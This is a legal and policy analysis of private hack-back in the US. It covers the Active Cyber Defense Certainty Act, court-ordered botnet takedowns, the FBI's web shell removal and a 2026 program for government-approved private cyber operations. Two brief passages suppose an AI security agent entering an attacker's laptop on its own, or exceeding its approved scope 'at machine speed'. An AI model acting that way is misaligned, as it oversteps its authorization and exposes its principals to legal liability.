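Before entering an attacker's computer, a defender would have had to notify the FBI's National Cyber Investigative Joint Task Force and wait for the FBI to acknowledge receipt. The May draft had required only the notice. The notice would have had to describe the breach, the intended target, and the defender's plans for preserving evidence and avoiding damage to intermediary systems. The FBI could also have asked for other information. A defender could have used beacons without giving notice.

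Forscey argued that this gave the FBI a veto, since it could block an operation by not replying, and the bill set no deadline or standard for its decision. Just Security found it unclear whether the sponsors meant the receipt to work as clearance. The bill also left open what would happen to a defender who skipped the notice, because the clause creating the defense didn't make notice a condition.

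The October version added a two-year pilot program of voluntary advance review. The FBI and other agencies could suggest changes to make a defender's plan lawful and technically better, but the FBI could choose which requests to handle first according to its resources. Nothing in the bill made a favorable review binding on prosecutors. Forscey asked why the government, if it had the time and information to improve a plan, would leave a private company to carry it out. The FBI's involvement might also have made the United States responsible under international law for what the company did, the problem raised by Eichensehr, in *Would the United States Be Responsible for Private Hacking?*

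Chesney had recommended that any such law require data collection on its use and expire after a year or two, so that Congress would have to reconsider it. The bill included both provisions. The Justice Department would have reported each March on the number of notices and on how well the notice and review procedures worked. The "exclusion from prosecution" would have expired two years after enactment, so Congress would have had only about two reports before it had to decide. The beacon exemption may have been permanent, because the bill used "exclusion from prosecution" as the heading of the section on entry, not the one on beacons. Levine, however, took the whole law to be temporary.

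### What the bill would have left in place

The bill would have given a defense to someone charged with entering a computer without authorization, but it would not have authorized the entry. As Just Security points out, a company could still have been prosecuted and had to prove its defense in court, whereas advocates of active defense wanted immunity from the start.

The bill also expressly preserved civil suits by any "United States person or entity" that a measure targeted. Foreign owners could probably have sued too, because the defense applied only to criminal prosecutions and the CFAA's right to sue isn't limited to Americans. Only the beacon exemption would have prevented such a suit.

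The bill would have amended only the CFAA. Just Security notes that entering and monitoring an attacker's network would probably count as electronic surveillance, so a defender with a complete defense to a CFAA charge might still have violated the Wiretap Act. State computer crime laws would also still have applied, and some are broader than the CFAA, according to Forscey.

### The hospital under the bill

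Suppose the bill had become law before the thief began sending the hospital's patient records to the small firm's server, and that he later opened them on his own laptop.

| Step | Protection from CFAA charges | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider plants beacons in the records | Yes | The thief copies them, and they only report back |
| The provider logs in to the firm's server | No | The firm's server is an intermediary system |
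| The provider reads files on the thief's laptop | Yes, after the FBI acknowledges the notice | It is gathering information on the attacker's computer |
| The provider deletes the hospital's records from the laptop | Uncertain | The sponsors' statements support it more clearly than the text |
| The provider wipes the laptop | No | It destroys information that isn't the hospital's |

The Act would protect the hospital at the first step, because a beacon would no longer expose it to a dispute over access, but not at the second, where it most needs to act. The hospital could argue that the thief had taken "primary control" of the server, but that would be hard to show if the firm still used the server for ordinary business.

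The hospital could regain protection only by reaching the laptop without passing through the firm's server, perhaps with an address from a beacon. It would then need to know that the laptop was the thief's and not another hijacked machine. It would also have to be the victim of a "persistent" intrusion, which would be easy to show if the thief had been in its network for weeks, but not if he took everything in one evening.

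The bill's wording would have covered the outside provider, because it allowed measures taken "by, or at the direction of," a defender. The beacon clause lacked that phrase and referred only to a defender who "uses" the beacon, but the hospital could answer that it was using beacons its provider had planted for it. If the provider's AI security agent decided on its own to enter the laptop, a prosecutor might argue that the hospital had never directed it to do so. A properly filed notice would have helped the hospital answer that argument, because the notice had to name the target. But the agent could not have responded within seconds if it had to wait for the FBI's receipt, and the transfer might well have finished first.

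### Was the bill looser or narrower than its critics said?

The bill was weakest on attribution. Its findings warned that only "qualified defenders with a high degree of confidence in attribution" should use these techniques, but no operative clause required defenders to be qualified or confident. Just Security asked whether Americans were comfortable letting any company with an IT department take on a foreign state. It proposed making the FBI's advance review mandatory, with a list of tools approved beforehand so that defenders wouldn't have to wait during an attack.

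The bill also handled honest mistakes badly. Suppose the hospital's provider entered the firm's server, sincerely believing it was the thief's. The ban on entering intermediary systems wouldn't apply, because the provider didn't intend to enter one. But the defense covered only entry to the attacker's computer, which this wasn't. If a court excused the mistake, the firm's only recourse would be to sue a foreign hospital. If it didn't, a careful provider that had notified the FBI could still be convicted. A clause requiring reasonable grounds for the belief would have dealt with both problems and answered Herb Lin's objection that the March draft imposed no duty of care.

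No act of Congress could have protected the hospital from another country's criminal law. The bill's findings acknowledged this and advised "extreme caution" about computers abroad. The bill was not limited to attackers' computers in the United States, although Levine wrote that it was. Just Security recounts a scenario from James Lewis, the analyst who commented on Google's case, in which China catches an American company hacking back and seeks the arrest of its chief executive through Interpol. The executive might be safe at home but unable to travel abroad.

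The sponsors thought critics misunderstood the bill. Graves objected to the label "hack back," and predicted in CyberScoop's *Rep. Graves* that better attribution would raise the conviction rate for cyberattacks, which he put at 1.5 percent. Levine called the bill "surprisingly well targeted." They were right that it wouldn't have legalized retaliation. It also wouldn't have excused flooding a server, wiping an attacker's disk or knowingly breaking into an innocent company's network.

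Still, the sponsors overstated the bill's safeguards. It ruled out only the intentional destruction of information that wasn't the victim's, but they claimed in a press release, reposted by The Ponder News (2017), that it forbade destroying information on anyone else's computer.

Because the bill's defense applied mainly to the attacker's own computer, it would also have been of little use to a victim who couldn't find that computer. The beacon exemption would probably have mattered more, since a victim can plant a beacon without knowing who the thief is. Barry Raveendran Greene, a reader of Levine's article, saw no point in the bill because he thought defenders could already do everything in it lawfully. That may be true of tracing an attack with the cooperation of each machine's owner, but not of entering an attacker's computer without permission.

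The Carnegie Endowment (2019) called the bill premature, potentially risky and of uncertain effectiveness, but accepted that government help often doesn't come. It suggested that the Justice Department start defining responsible private conduct by choosing whom to prosecute, while the United States sought common standards with other countries. This would avoid writing a broad exception into law before anyone knew how it would work. But it would also leave companies dependent on prosecutors' restraint, and the bill was meant to give them certainty.

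### What happened to the bill, and what followed?

Neither version reached a vote on the House floor. The 2017 version had ten sponsors, seven of them Republicans, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan (*Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act*, 2017). It went to the House Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee on November 1, 2017, and never left. The 2019 version had 19 sponsors, 14 Republicans and five Democrats. LegiScan records no action on it after it reached the same subcommittee on June 28, 2019.

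In 2021 Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, proposed studying the question first. Whitehouse said the ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel pipeline operator, showed the need to explore "a regulated process" for companies to respond (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse's *Whitehouse, Daines Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Support Private Sector’s Ability*, 2021). Their *Study on Cyber-Attack Response Options Act* (2021) would have given the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on letting companies take "proportional actions" under a federal agency's oversight. The department would have recommended which agencies could authorize such actions, which companies could take them, and how certain those companies must be of the attacker's identity. Graves's bill had left those decisions largely to the victim. Both bills died in committee.

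No later federal bill appears to have revived Graves's approach. KERA News' *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026) reports that two Republican congressmen have since proposed cyber "privateers," but a privateer acts under a government commission, not on a victim's own decision.

In 2026 a former commander of the US Army's Computer Emergency Response Team argued for a narrower right to self-help in The Cipher Brief's *The Forty-Year Cyber Policy Failure Congress Refuses to Address*. He would let a victim act against the "next hop," the first machine to receive stolen data, but only to interrupt a transfer in progress. The victim would have to act reasonably and report what it did, and would be liable for abuse. He asked Congress only to hold a hearing on this question, not to pass Graves's bill.

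Unlike Graves's bill, his proposal would cover the hospital's problem, because the next hop is the small firm's server. He accepts that such machines often belong to innocent people and would protect them by requiring a proportionate response. A hospital that sees its records being stolen can also block the connection, which he overlooks when he claims it can only document the theft and call the FBI. The hospital would therefore need the new right only when it couldn't safely block the connection.

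## What can companies do to attackers' infrastructure with a court order?

With a court order, a company can cut attackers off from their servers and domain names. It sues the attackers, usually without knowing who they are, and obtains an order for hosting companies and domain registrars to carry out. Those firms already control the machines or records involved, so nobody has to enter a computer without permission. However, attackers often rebuild afterward, and one poorly targeted order cut off millions of innocent users.

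### How the lawsuit works

Malicious software often finds its command-and-control server by looking up a domain name. A registrar sells the name, and a registry keeps the master list of names with a given ending, such as .com. If either one points the name to the plaintiff's server, infected computers connect there and the attacker loses contact with them. If the software uses a numeric address instead, the company hosting the server at that address can disconnect it.

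The plaintiff sues "John Does" and asks the court to seal the case so that the attackers don't learn of it and move their infrastructure. It also asks for a temporary restraining order without notifying them. Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this if sworn facts show that the plaintiff would suffer irreparable harm before the other side could be heard. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The plaintiff then seeks a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

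The docket in Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), from a suit in Miami over two families of malware, shows how quickly this can happen.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| June 10 | Microsoft files a sealed complaint against five John Does |
| June 11 | The judge grants a restraining order and lets Microsoft demand evidence early |
| June 24 | Microsoft publishes a notice to the defendants online |
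| June 25 | The judge modifies the restraining order |
| July 7 | The judge grants a preliminary injunction |

### What the judge checks

A company seeking a court order needs a legal claim of its own. In *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2020), Microsoft sued in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia under the CFAA, which lets victims sue attackers, and the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It added three older claims: trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's movable property), conversion (treating that property as one's own) and unjust enrichment. Google has also used the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote to combat organized crime.

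The injunction in *Google LLC v. Does 1–25* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, sets out the judge's reasoning. Google had sued the operators of BadBox 2.0, a botnet of more than ten million devices. The judge first found that he had power over the defendants, because they had infected devices in New York. He then applied four tests:

- **Irreparable harm.** The operators could use the botnet for ransomware at any moment, were damaging Google's reputation, and probably wouldn't pay damages if they lost.
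- **Likely success.** Google had good evidence that the defendants had sent malicious code to people's devices without consent, and that this had cost Google more than $5,000 in a year.
- **Balance of hardships.** The defendants had no legitimate reason to keep running the botnet.
- **Public interest.** They were infecting new devices and defrauding more people every day.

The judge barred the defendants from operating the botnet anywhere in the world. He also let Google serve the order on hosting companies and request their "best efforts" to block traffic, disable the associated servers and preserve records identifying the customers. The hosts were asked to keep quiet until they had finished. If they found content belonging to anyone else, they were asked to move it to new domains and tell its owners. Because these were requests, their success depended heavily on the hosts' cooperation.

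### TrickBot

Criminals used the TrickBot botnet to steal bank logins and spread ransomware. By October 2020 it had infected over a million devices. Microsoft sued the botnet's unknown operators in Virginia on October 6, according to Krebs on Security, and announced six days later that it had disrupted the botnet. Microsoft's co-plaintiff was the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which banks exchange warnings about attacks.

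According to Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020), its investigators analyzed about 61,000 samples of the TrickBot malware. They watched infected computers receive instructions from servers and so learned the servers' exact addresses. Microsoft also made copyright claims for the first time in such a case, over TrickBot's use of Microsoft's code. It expected these claims to help abroad, since more countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws.

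Microsoft said the court's order allowed it and its partners to disable the addresses and make the servers' contents inaccessible. Symantec's *Trickbot* says the same order directed hosting providers to take the infrastructure down. The difference matters because a hosting provider can disconnect a machine without hacking it.

By October 18, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 120 of the 128 servers they had identified, or 94 percent, according to Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020). These were 62 of the 69 original servers and 58 of the 59 replacements the operators tried to bring online. The other seven original servers were hijacked devices belonging to other people. Internet providers were trying to clean such devices, mostly routers, without interrupting their owners' traffic.

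Microsoft went back to court for further orders as replacement servers appeared. It said it had found new servers, worked out the legal route and disabled them in less than three hours. One provider acted within six minutes of hearing from Microsoft.

TrickBot recovered anyway. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at the security firm Intel 471 saw it working again three days after Microsoft's announcement. In the following 11 months, Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues at the security firm Check Point counted more than 140,000 new victims. TrickBot was the most common malware in their rankings for May, June and September 2021.

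The 94 percent figure therefore measures the share of known servers that Microsoft disabled, not how much crime it prevented. The lawsuit's effect is also hard to separate from that of US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, which was attacking TrickBot at about the same time. Still, a few weeks of disruption may have been worth the effort even though the botnet survived, because Microsoft's immediate aim was to protect the November 3 election. Microsoft had described the action as a disruption, not a permanent takedown, and it reported that the operators were spending their time rebuilding and had turned to a rival gang to spread their software.

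### RaccoonO365 and IPIDEA

RaccoonO365 was a subscription service that sold kits for imitating Microsoft's emails and login pages. Its customers had stolen at least 5,000 passwords in 94 countries and targeted at least 20 US health care organizations, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). Microsoft and Health-ISAC, the health sector's counterpart to the banks' group, sued in New York, according to Security Boulevard's *Microsoft DCU’s Takedown of RaccoonO365* (2025). They named a Nigerian man, Joshua Ogundipe, and four John Does as defendants.

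Microsoft (2025) announced in September that it had used the court's order to seize 338 websites. This case moved more slowly than the one in Miami. The lawsuit began in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft and Cloudflare Dismantle RaccoonO365 Phishing Service* (2025), and the seizures took several days in September. Cloudflare, which provides services to websites, coordinated with the lawsuit and blocked more than 200 domains. The seizures stopped criminals from using those sites to steal more passwords, but they couldn't undo earlier thefts or put Ogundipe in custody.

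In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, a residential proxy network. Such networks sell access to other people's home internet connections so that customers' traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Many of the people whose connections IPIDEA used had unknowingly installed apps containing its code. Google had earlier announced plans for a "disruption unit," which its threat intelligence chief, Sandra Joyce, said would look for opportunities to "take down some type of campaign or operation" (Digital Watch's *Disruption unit planned by Google to boost proactive cyber defence*). Lawfare treats the IPIDEA action as part of that effort.

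Google said in *Here's how we disrupted a massive, malicious proxy network* (2026) that it took down IPIDEA's online storefront and "took them to court." Court orders removed domains that ran the network and domains that advertised it. Google also shared technical details with other companies and used Android's built-in protection against apps that contained IPIDEA's code.

These measures cut the network by about 40 percent, according to early data in CyberScoop's *Google’s disruption rips millions out of devices out of malicious network*. Lumen, a telecommunications company that helped Google, saw a daily average of about 8.5 million devices connecting to IPIDEA's servers before the measures and about 5 million afterward. Both figures leave out devices that Lumen couldn't see.

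Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (July 2026) acknowledges that proxy operators who lose their own devices start buying capacity from competitors, so their customers may notice little change. By then, Google had moved against another network, NetNut, in coordination with the FBI. Among other measures, it disabled Google accounts that NetNut used to control its malware. Google could do this under its own terms of service, without a court order.

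### The No-IP seizure

In 2014 Microsoft used a court order against a legitimate business, Vitalwerks, with much worse results. Vitalwerks ran No-IP, a dynamic DNS service, which keeps a domain name pointed at a computer whose numeric address changes. Criminals used some of No-IP's domain names to control malware, but many people used others for home servers or small websites.

Microsoft persuaded a federal court in Nevada to give it control of nearly two dozen No-IP domains, Krebs on Security (2014) reported. It planned to block only the malicious traffic, but technical faults stopped much of the legitimate traffic too. Kaspersky's *Gone fubar* reported that almost 2 million users suffered outages, and iTnews' *Microsoft criticised for heavy-handed No-IP domain seizure* reported that four million hosts were down. The figures probably differ because one customer can have several host names.

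The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says neither Vitalwerks nor its customers had any warning. It reports that Microsoft began returning the domains two days later and then settled, admitting that Vitalwerks "was not knowingly involved" in the abuse. *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown* (Lemos, 2014) reports that the last users got back online after nearly a week.

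The seizure disrupted about a quarter of the advanced hacking groups that Kaspersky was tracking, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft's Seizure Of No-IP Domains Disrupted Criminals & Innocents Alike*. But the usual reason for secrecy, that criminals who hear of a lawsuit can move their servers overnight, was weak here. No-IP was an established company with millions of customers and couldn't move overnight, and Microsoft could have asked it to remove the abusive names. Because only Microsoft was in court, nobody told the judge how many people depended on the domains or questioned whether the filtering would work.

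### The FBI's removal of web shells

In early 2021 hackers broke into many thousands of Microsoft Exchange email servers and left behind web shells, small programs that let an intruder return and give the server commands. Many owners removed them after public warnings, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had them weeks later. In April the Justice Department announced that a federal court in Texas had authorized the FBI to remove one hacking group's remaining shells.

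FBI agents connected to each shell, copied it as evidence and used it to send a command that made the server delete the shell. They didn't ask the servers' owners first, but tried to notify them afterward. They didn't install security updates or look for other malware, so a server could remain vulnerable.

The FBI's operation was much closer to hack-back than the civil cases were. Google used its injunction to ask hosts to act on systems they already ran, whereas the FBI's warrant let agents enter and alter innocent people's computers. The CFAA's exemption for law enforcement covers the FBI, but not a security company acting on its own initiative.

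The owners stood to benefit, since anyone who could use the shells could get into their servers, and deleting one known file was a very limited intrusion. But the FBI made the choice for them, and an owner might reasonably have preferred a phone call instead. The case for acting without consent is strongest when, as here, the fix is small and many owners have failed to respond to warnings. It would be weaker for a fix such as a software update, which could stop a hospital's other programs from working.

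### Speed and scrutiny

Judges rarely seem to refuse these requests. The U.S. Department of Justice noted in a brief seeking its own order against the Dridex botnet that Microsoft had obtained an injunction in every civil case it had brought against botnet operators. In May 2026 a court fully granted another Microsoft request, in a case about fraudulently obtained certificates that made malware look trustworthy (Internet Cases (2026)).

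That record may reflect Microsoft's careful preparation, since it had studied TrickBot for years before it sued. It also reflects the lack of an opponent. Botnet operators would have to identify themselves to contest an order, so the judge usually hears only the plaintiff's evidence. As a result, the procedure is a better way to establish that a botnet is criminal than to identify others who use the same domain or server.

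Even so, a court order provides checks that were missing when Blue Security acted against spammers on its own. The plaintiff has to swear to its evidence and list its targets before anyone acts. Rule 65 also generally requires the plaintiff to post security to compensate anyone the court wrongly restrains. The case file usually becomes public, and a person harmed by mistake knows whom to hold responsible. No-IP got its domains back within days partly because it knew who had them. Under the August 2026 memorandum, federal officials would decide on operations instead of a judge.

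Courts could reduce the risk to bystanders without slowing urgent cases much. A judge could require the plaintiff to notify any established business whose service the order would disrupt, and to show that it has tested its plan for separating legitimate traffic from malicious. The judge could still let the plaintiff proceed without notifying the criminals.

### Could an order have helped the hospital?

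The hospital almost certainly could not get a court order while the copying was under way. In the Miami case, the judge acted within a day of the complaint, but Microsoft had already investigated before filing it. The hospital would start with only an address and a time, and the thief might finish in an evening.

An order that another company had already obtained might work faster. If the thief belonged to a botnet that Microsoft was already fighting in court, the hospital's provider could pass the server's address to Microsoft, which might get it disabled within hours, as it did with TrickBot's replacement servers. But the small firm's server, like the hijacked routers in that case, has an innocent owner who may need it for other work, so a judge should hesitate to have it shut down completely. The firm is also abroad, and it and its host may not have to obey a US court. *Microsoft tries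 to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020) reported that experts had similar doubts about TrickBot, because many of its addresses were in countries unlikely to cooperate.

A lawsuit would be more useful to the hospital after the theft. The cost of responding would probably exceed the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, so the hospital could sue the thief as a John Doe. It could ask the judge to order US registrars, hosts and email providers to hand over records that might identify him. If he controlled the firm's server through a domain registered in the United States, the judge could order the domain redirected. A hospital probably couldn't afford an investigation on Microsoft's scale, but it could contribute evidence to a joint case like the one Health-ISAC brought.

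During the theft, the provider would do better to call the server's hosting company, which can often suspend the service under its own terms without waiting for a court order.

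## Can the US government authorize companies to hack on its behalf?

The US government can probably authorize companies to hack on its behalf, as long as federal officials direct the operation and the company does only what they have approved. The CFAA exempts law enforcement activity, and the program that President Trump ordered in August 2026 depends on that exemption. But no court has decided whether the exemption covers a private contractor, and US approval doesn't bind other countries' courts. The program also gives victims no new right to act for themselves.

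### Letters of marque

The United States has licensed private force against foreigners before. A letter of marque was a government commission that let a privately owned ship capture enemy vessels, which would otherwise have been piracy. A letter of reprisal was originally closer to hack-back. If foreigners robbed a merchant and he could get no justice from their rulers, the letter let him seize foreign goods up to the value of his loss. The Constitution gives Congress, not the president, the power to grant these letters.

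Privateers usually posted a bond for good behavior, and a prize court decided whether a captured ship was a lawful target before anyone could sell it. But their income came from what they captured, so they had a reason to stretch the rules. The main European powers renounced privateering in 1856. The United States never signed their declaration, but it hasn't commissioned a privateer since the War of 1812.

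Some members of Congress want to revive letters of marque. H.R. 4988, a 2025 House bill, proposed issuing them against cybercriminals. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee of Utah and Representative Tim Burchett of Tennessee, both Republicans, introduced the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A program that does not exist yet*, the act would let the president issue letters against foreign cyber threats and would require recipients to post bonds and log their actions. Neither bill appears to have passed either chamber.

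Modern letters of marque would lack the main advantage of a prize court. A captured ship stayed in harbor while a judge examined the case, and the judge could return it if the privateer had taken it by mistake. A judge can't give an innocent firm back the working days it lost when a privateer crashed its server. If cyber privateers were paid from the cryptocurrency they seized, they would also have the same incentive to loot that led Rosenzweig and colleagues to reject letters of marque.

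Congress could pass a statute that amends the CFAA or gives companies immunity from lawsuits, but a presidential memorandum can't do either.

### The strategy and order of March 2026

On March 6, 2026, the administration issued a national cyber strategy and an executive order on cybercrime. There had been speculation that the strategy might authorize companies to hack back, according to WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026). In the strategy, the administration instead promised to "unleash the private sector by creating incentives to identify and disrupt adversary networks" (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*).

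The strategy didn't define "disrupt," which could mean anything from reporting a malicious domain to crashing a server. Cooper and Chertoff note that it did not expressly authorize companies to conduct operations. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration isn’t pushing companies to conduct cyber offense*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described a modest role in which companies keep the government informed of the threats they face.

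Executive Order 14390, "Combating Cybercrime, Fraud, and Predatory Schemes Against American Citizens," directed federal agencies to review their technical, diplomatic and other tools and submit a plan naming the criminal organizations behind scam centers and cybercrime, according to The Paypers' *Trump signs executive order targeting cyber enabled fraud and scams*. Under the order, the response would include "potential offensive actions," Athrappully (2026) reports in *Trump administration announces threat disruption center to combat cybercrime*. Five months later, the August memorandum gave private companies a part in those actions.

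### Which operations and targets does the memorandum allow?

The August 12 memorandum directs the National Coordination Center to create the program. The Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) jointly lead this federal command center. US companies that pass vetting become Participating Companies and work under contract to one of the two departments.

Companies may take part in Cyber Surveillance Operations, which secretly collect information from a system without its owner's permission, and Cyber Effects Operations, which disrupt or destroy systems or data. A company may use what it learns through surveillance to prepare a later disruption. Surveillance can itself include temporary disruption, provided nobody intends it to affect whether the system is usable. A company that accidentally crashed a server while searching it might therefore still meet the definition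 of surveillance.

The only permitted targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the US government, Americans or US interests. A group doesn't qualify if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or is "wholly operated" under a government's direction. Officials must assume a group has no such connection "unless clear intelligence exists" to establish one.

The word "wholly" widens this category. A gang that robs Americans for profit and occasionally does jobs for its country's intelligence service would remain a permitted target, even if US officials had proof of those jobs. Cooper and Chertoff think the presumption reflects foreign governments' use of criminal proxies whose links to the state are hard to prove. They suggest disrupting proxies may be one of the program's priorities.

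Russia is a particularly difficult case because the line between criminal hackers and the government is hard to draw there (DiMolfetta, 2026, *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program*). Under the memorandum, US officials treat a group as criminal when they are unsure whether it has government ties, so the less they know about its connections, the more easily it qualifies as a target. The foreign government may still regard an operation against its proxy as an operation against itself.

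The presumption also covers only a group's link to a state, so someone still has to show that the target is a foreign group that commits cybercrime against Americans.

### From proposal to written approval

The memorandum leaves much of the workflow to operating procedures and a classified annex, but a proposal would probably go through these steps:

1. A business or a government agency gives a Participating Company information about a threat.
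2. The company uses a standard template to propose a target and an operation.
3. Officials compare the plan with the work of other law enforcement, military, diplomatic and intelligence agencies, so that one agency doesn't shut down a server that another is secretly watching.
4. If the plan is directed at an American or raises issues under the Constitution, federal law or international law, the Justice Department reviews it, and the government gets any authorization it needs, which may include a court's.
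5. The program's two executive directors, one from each department, coordinate and give the company written approval and direction.

The company may not act before the last step. This requirement applies to each operation, so a general license to pursue a particular gang wouldn't satisfy it.

It is less clear who would do the hacking. The memorandum defines Participating Companies as firms that the government will authorize "to conduct cyber operations," but the clause that gives the directors their power refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments." ComplexDiscovery points out that companies might carry out the operations themselves, or might only propose targets and build tools for federal employees to use. A company that never touches a foreign system would face much less legal risk. The definition of Participating Companies favors the first reading.

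### Limits on an operation

The directors may not approve an operation that results in a "Critical Outcome." An action counts as one if it is *likely* to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Cooper and Chertoff note that the memorandum doesn't specify whether a more senior official could approve such an operation.

The likelihood test leaves a gap. Suppose a company proposes to disable a hijacked computer without knowing that it belongs to an emergency call center. Nothing in the proposal would make death seem likely, so the directors could approve it. A one-in-ten chance of killing someone might not count as "likely" either, although few people would accept that risk to stop a fraud. The directors could close part of this gap by requiring companies to find out what a machine does before they disable it.

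A company must also tell the National Coordination Center immediately if it comes to believe, on reasonable grounds, that an approved operation *may* have a Critical Outcome. This is a lower threshold, but the clause requires the company only to give notice, not to stop the operation.

A company that discovers its activity has gone beyond what the directors approved must stop the operation, notify the center and carry out "minimization," which usually means limiting the use and storage of information about people who weren't the target. The memorandum's examples of exceeding approval are the unintentional targeting of an American, a computer in the United States or a computer that an American controls. It gives no similar example for innocent foreigners, who would benefit from the duty to stop only if the directors had put their computers outside the limits of the operation.

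The departments may also require a company to post a bond or escrow of at least $1 million, which it would forfeit if it broke its contract. Unlike Rule 65 on court orders, the memorandum doesn't reserve the money for people harmed by mistake. A million dollars could also be small compared with the cost of a mistake in a shared data center.

### Does the law enforcement exemption cover contractors?

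The program needs an exemption from the CFAA because the memorandum describes surveillance as access "without authorization," the statute's own term. A president can't waive a criminal statute, and the memorandum directs the center to comply with the CFAA. The memorandum evidently relies on subsection (f) of the act, which exempts "any lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of a law enforcement or intelligence agency.

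The argument for covering contractors is that the exemption protects an agency's *activity* and doesn't require its employees to carry it out. If federal officials choose the target, approve the plan and supervise the work, the operation is arguably the government's, even if a contractor performs it. The memorandum supports this argument by requiring companies to act "exclusively" on the government's behalf. Stewart Baker and Orin Kerr both accepted that a company can work under a law enforcement agency's authority.

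However, Congress listed the agencies it wanted to exempt and didn't mention private parties. A company that found the target, wrote the plan and ran the operation might look more like the government's licensee than its instrument. The argument for exempting the company would be weakest if officials approved proposals in bulk without checking the evidence.

The words "lawfully authorized" raise a separate problem, because they seem to require the agency to have legal authority from another source. Cooper and Chertoff consider the phrase largely undefined. When law enforcement agencies disrupted botnets in the past, they usually had court approval, foreign partners or both, so judges didn't have to decide how far subsection (f) reaches. The FBI, for example, had court approval when it removed web shells from Exchange servers. Whether an operation under the new program also needs a judge's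 approval may depend on where it takes place and what it collects. ComplexDiscovery reports that lawyers at Mayer Brown have asked whether some of the collection would be electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

Close supervision also creates a problem for prosecutors. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by a private person only when that person acts as the government's instrument. Firmer direction from officials strengthens a company's claim to the exemption, but it also makes it harder to argue that the company's searches were private. A defendant could then ask who approved the search, which targets were approved and whether the company stayed within its instructions. ComplexDiscovery warns that commercial threat-intelligence systems weren't built to keep records of these details.

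The argument for the exemption is fairly strong when officials actually control the operation. The Justice Department is unlikely to charge a company for following the department's own written instructions, so the first legal test may come from someone suing over a damaged server or a defendant seeking to exclude the evidence. A later administration could also interpret the law differently. Cooper, Chertoff and a colleague had advised companies in March not to rely on informal assurances that prosecutors would not charge them.

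### What approval doesn't protect

Even if subsection (f) covers contractors, it is an exemption from only one statute.

| Legal risk to the company | Possible protection | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Federal hacking charge | Subsection (f) | No court has decided whether it covers contractors |
| Lawsuit under the CFAA | Subsection (f), because an exempt act wouldn't violate the statute | The same uncertainty |
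| State tort lawsuit | Immunity for contractors who follow federal orders | It doesn't cover acts the government didn't order or authorize |
| State criminal charge | Constitutional immunity for people carrying out federal duties | Courts developed it for federal officers |
| Foreign charge or lawsuit | None from the memorandum | Another country needn't recognize US approval |

The immunity from state charges comes from *In re Neagle*, an 1890 Supreme Court case about a federal marshal who killed a man while protecting a judge. Cooper and Chertoff say it is unclear whether private companies can claim this immunity.

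Courts have been more willing to protect contractors from tort suits over work the government told them to do. The Supreme Court recently limited that protection in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* A soldier wounded in a 2016 suicide bombing at a US air base in Afghanistan had sued Fluor, a military contractor, over its supervision of the worker who carried out the attack. As Cooper and Chertoff read the decision, a contractor can't claim the government's immunity for conduct the government didn't specifically order or authorize.

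Suppose the directors approve a search of one server in a criminal network, and an employee finds a link to a second server and follows it. Even if he has good reasons, the company has no written approval for the second search, so it would probably have to defend itself without the government's immunity and could also lose its bond. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that AI agents could exceed their limits in this way "at machine speed."

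The scope of the written approval is therefore a company's main legal protection. A vague approval would help little, because a contractor has to show that the government ordered the contractor's actions. If the approval is very narrow, the company could easily exceed it by accident. Companies will want approvals that name the systems and permitted actions and include a quick way to add another server.

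The memorandum doesn't commit the government to reimbursing companies' legal costs or address how participation affects their insurance. In October, the lawyers Weinstein, Podair and Saini (2026) were still raising the problem in *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators*.

### What the program offers the hospital

The hospital still can't enter the small firm's server. Its outside provider can't either, unless the government admits the provider to the program and the directors approve that particular operation. The memorandum leaves both free to take defensive measures that are already lawful.

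The hospital can give information to a Participating Company under a commercial agreement. The memorandum covers threat information that a business collects "in the course of" its normal activities. The hospital's logs, which show the server's address and the time and volume of the transfer, should qualify. Information it got by breaking into the server probably wouldn't, so the hospital can't hack first and give the program the results afterward.

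The Participating Company might have trouble turning those logs into a proposal. The thief may be working alone or from inside the United States, and in either case he wouldn't be a foreign criminal group. Even if he belongs to one, the server belongs to an innocent firm. The memorandum doesn't expressly allow or forbid operations on a machine that a criminal group has hijacked. Criminals usually work through such machines, so this is one of the most important issues for the procedures to cover.

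The memorandum creates no enforceable rights, so the hospital would have no right to insist on an operation, to learn what happened or to get its records back. Several agencies would also have to review the proposal, and the thief might finish in an evening, so the program is better suited to disrupting a gang before its next attack than to stopping an attack already under way.

Locke thought that a community that takes over a member's claim against a foreigner must seek reparation for the injury, but the memorandum doesn't oblige the government to do anything for the hospital.

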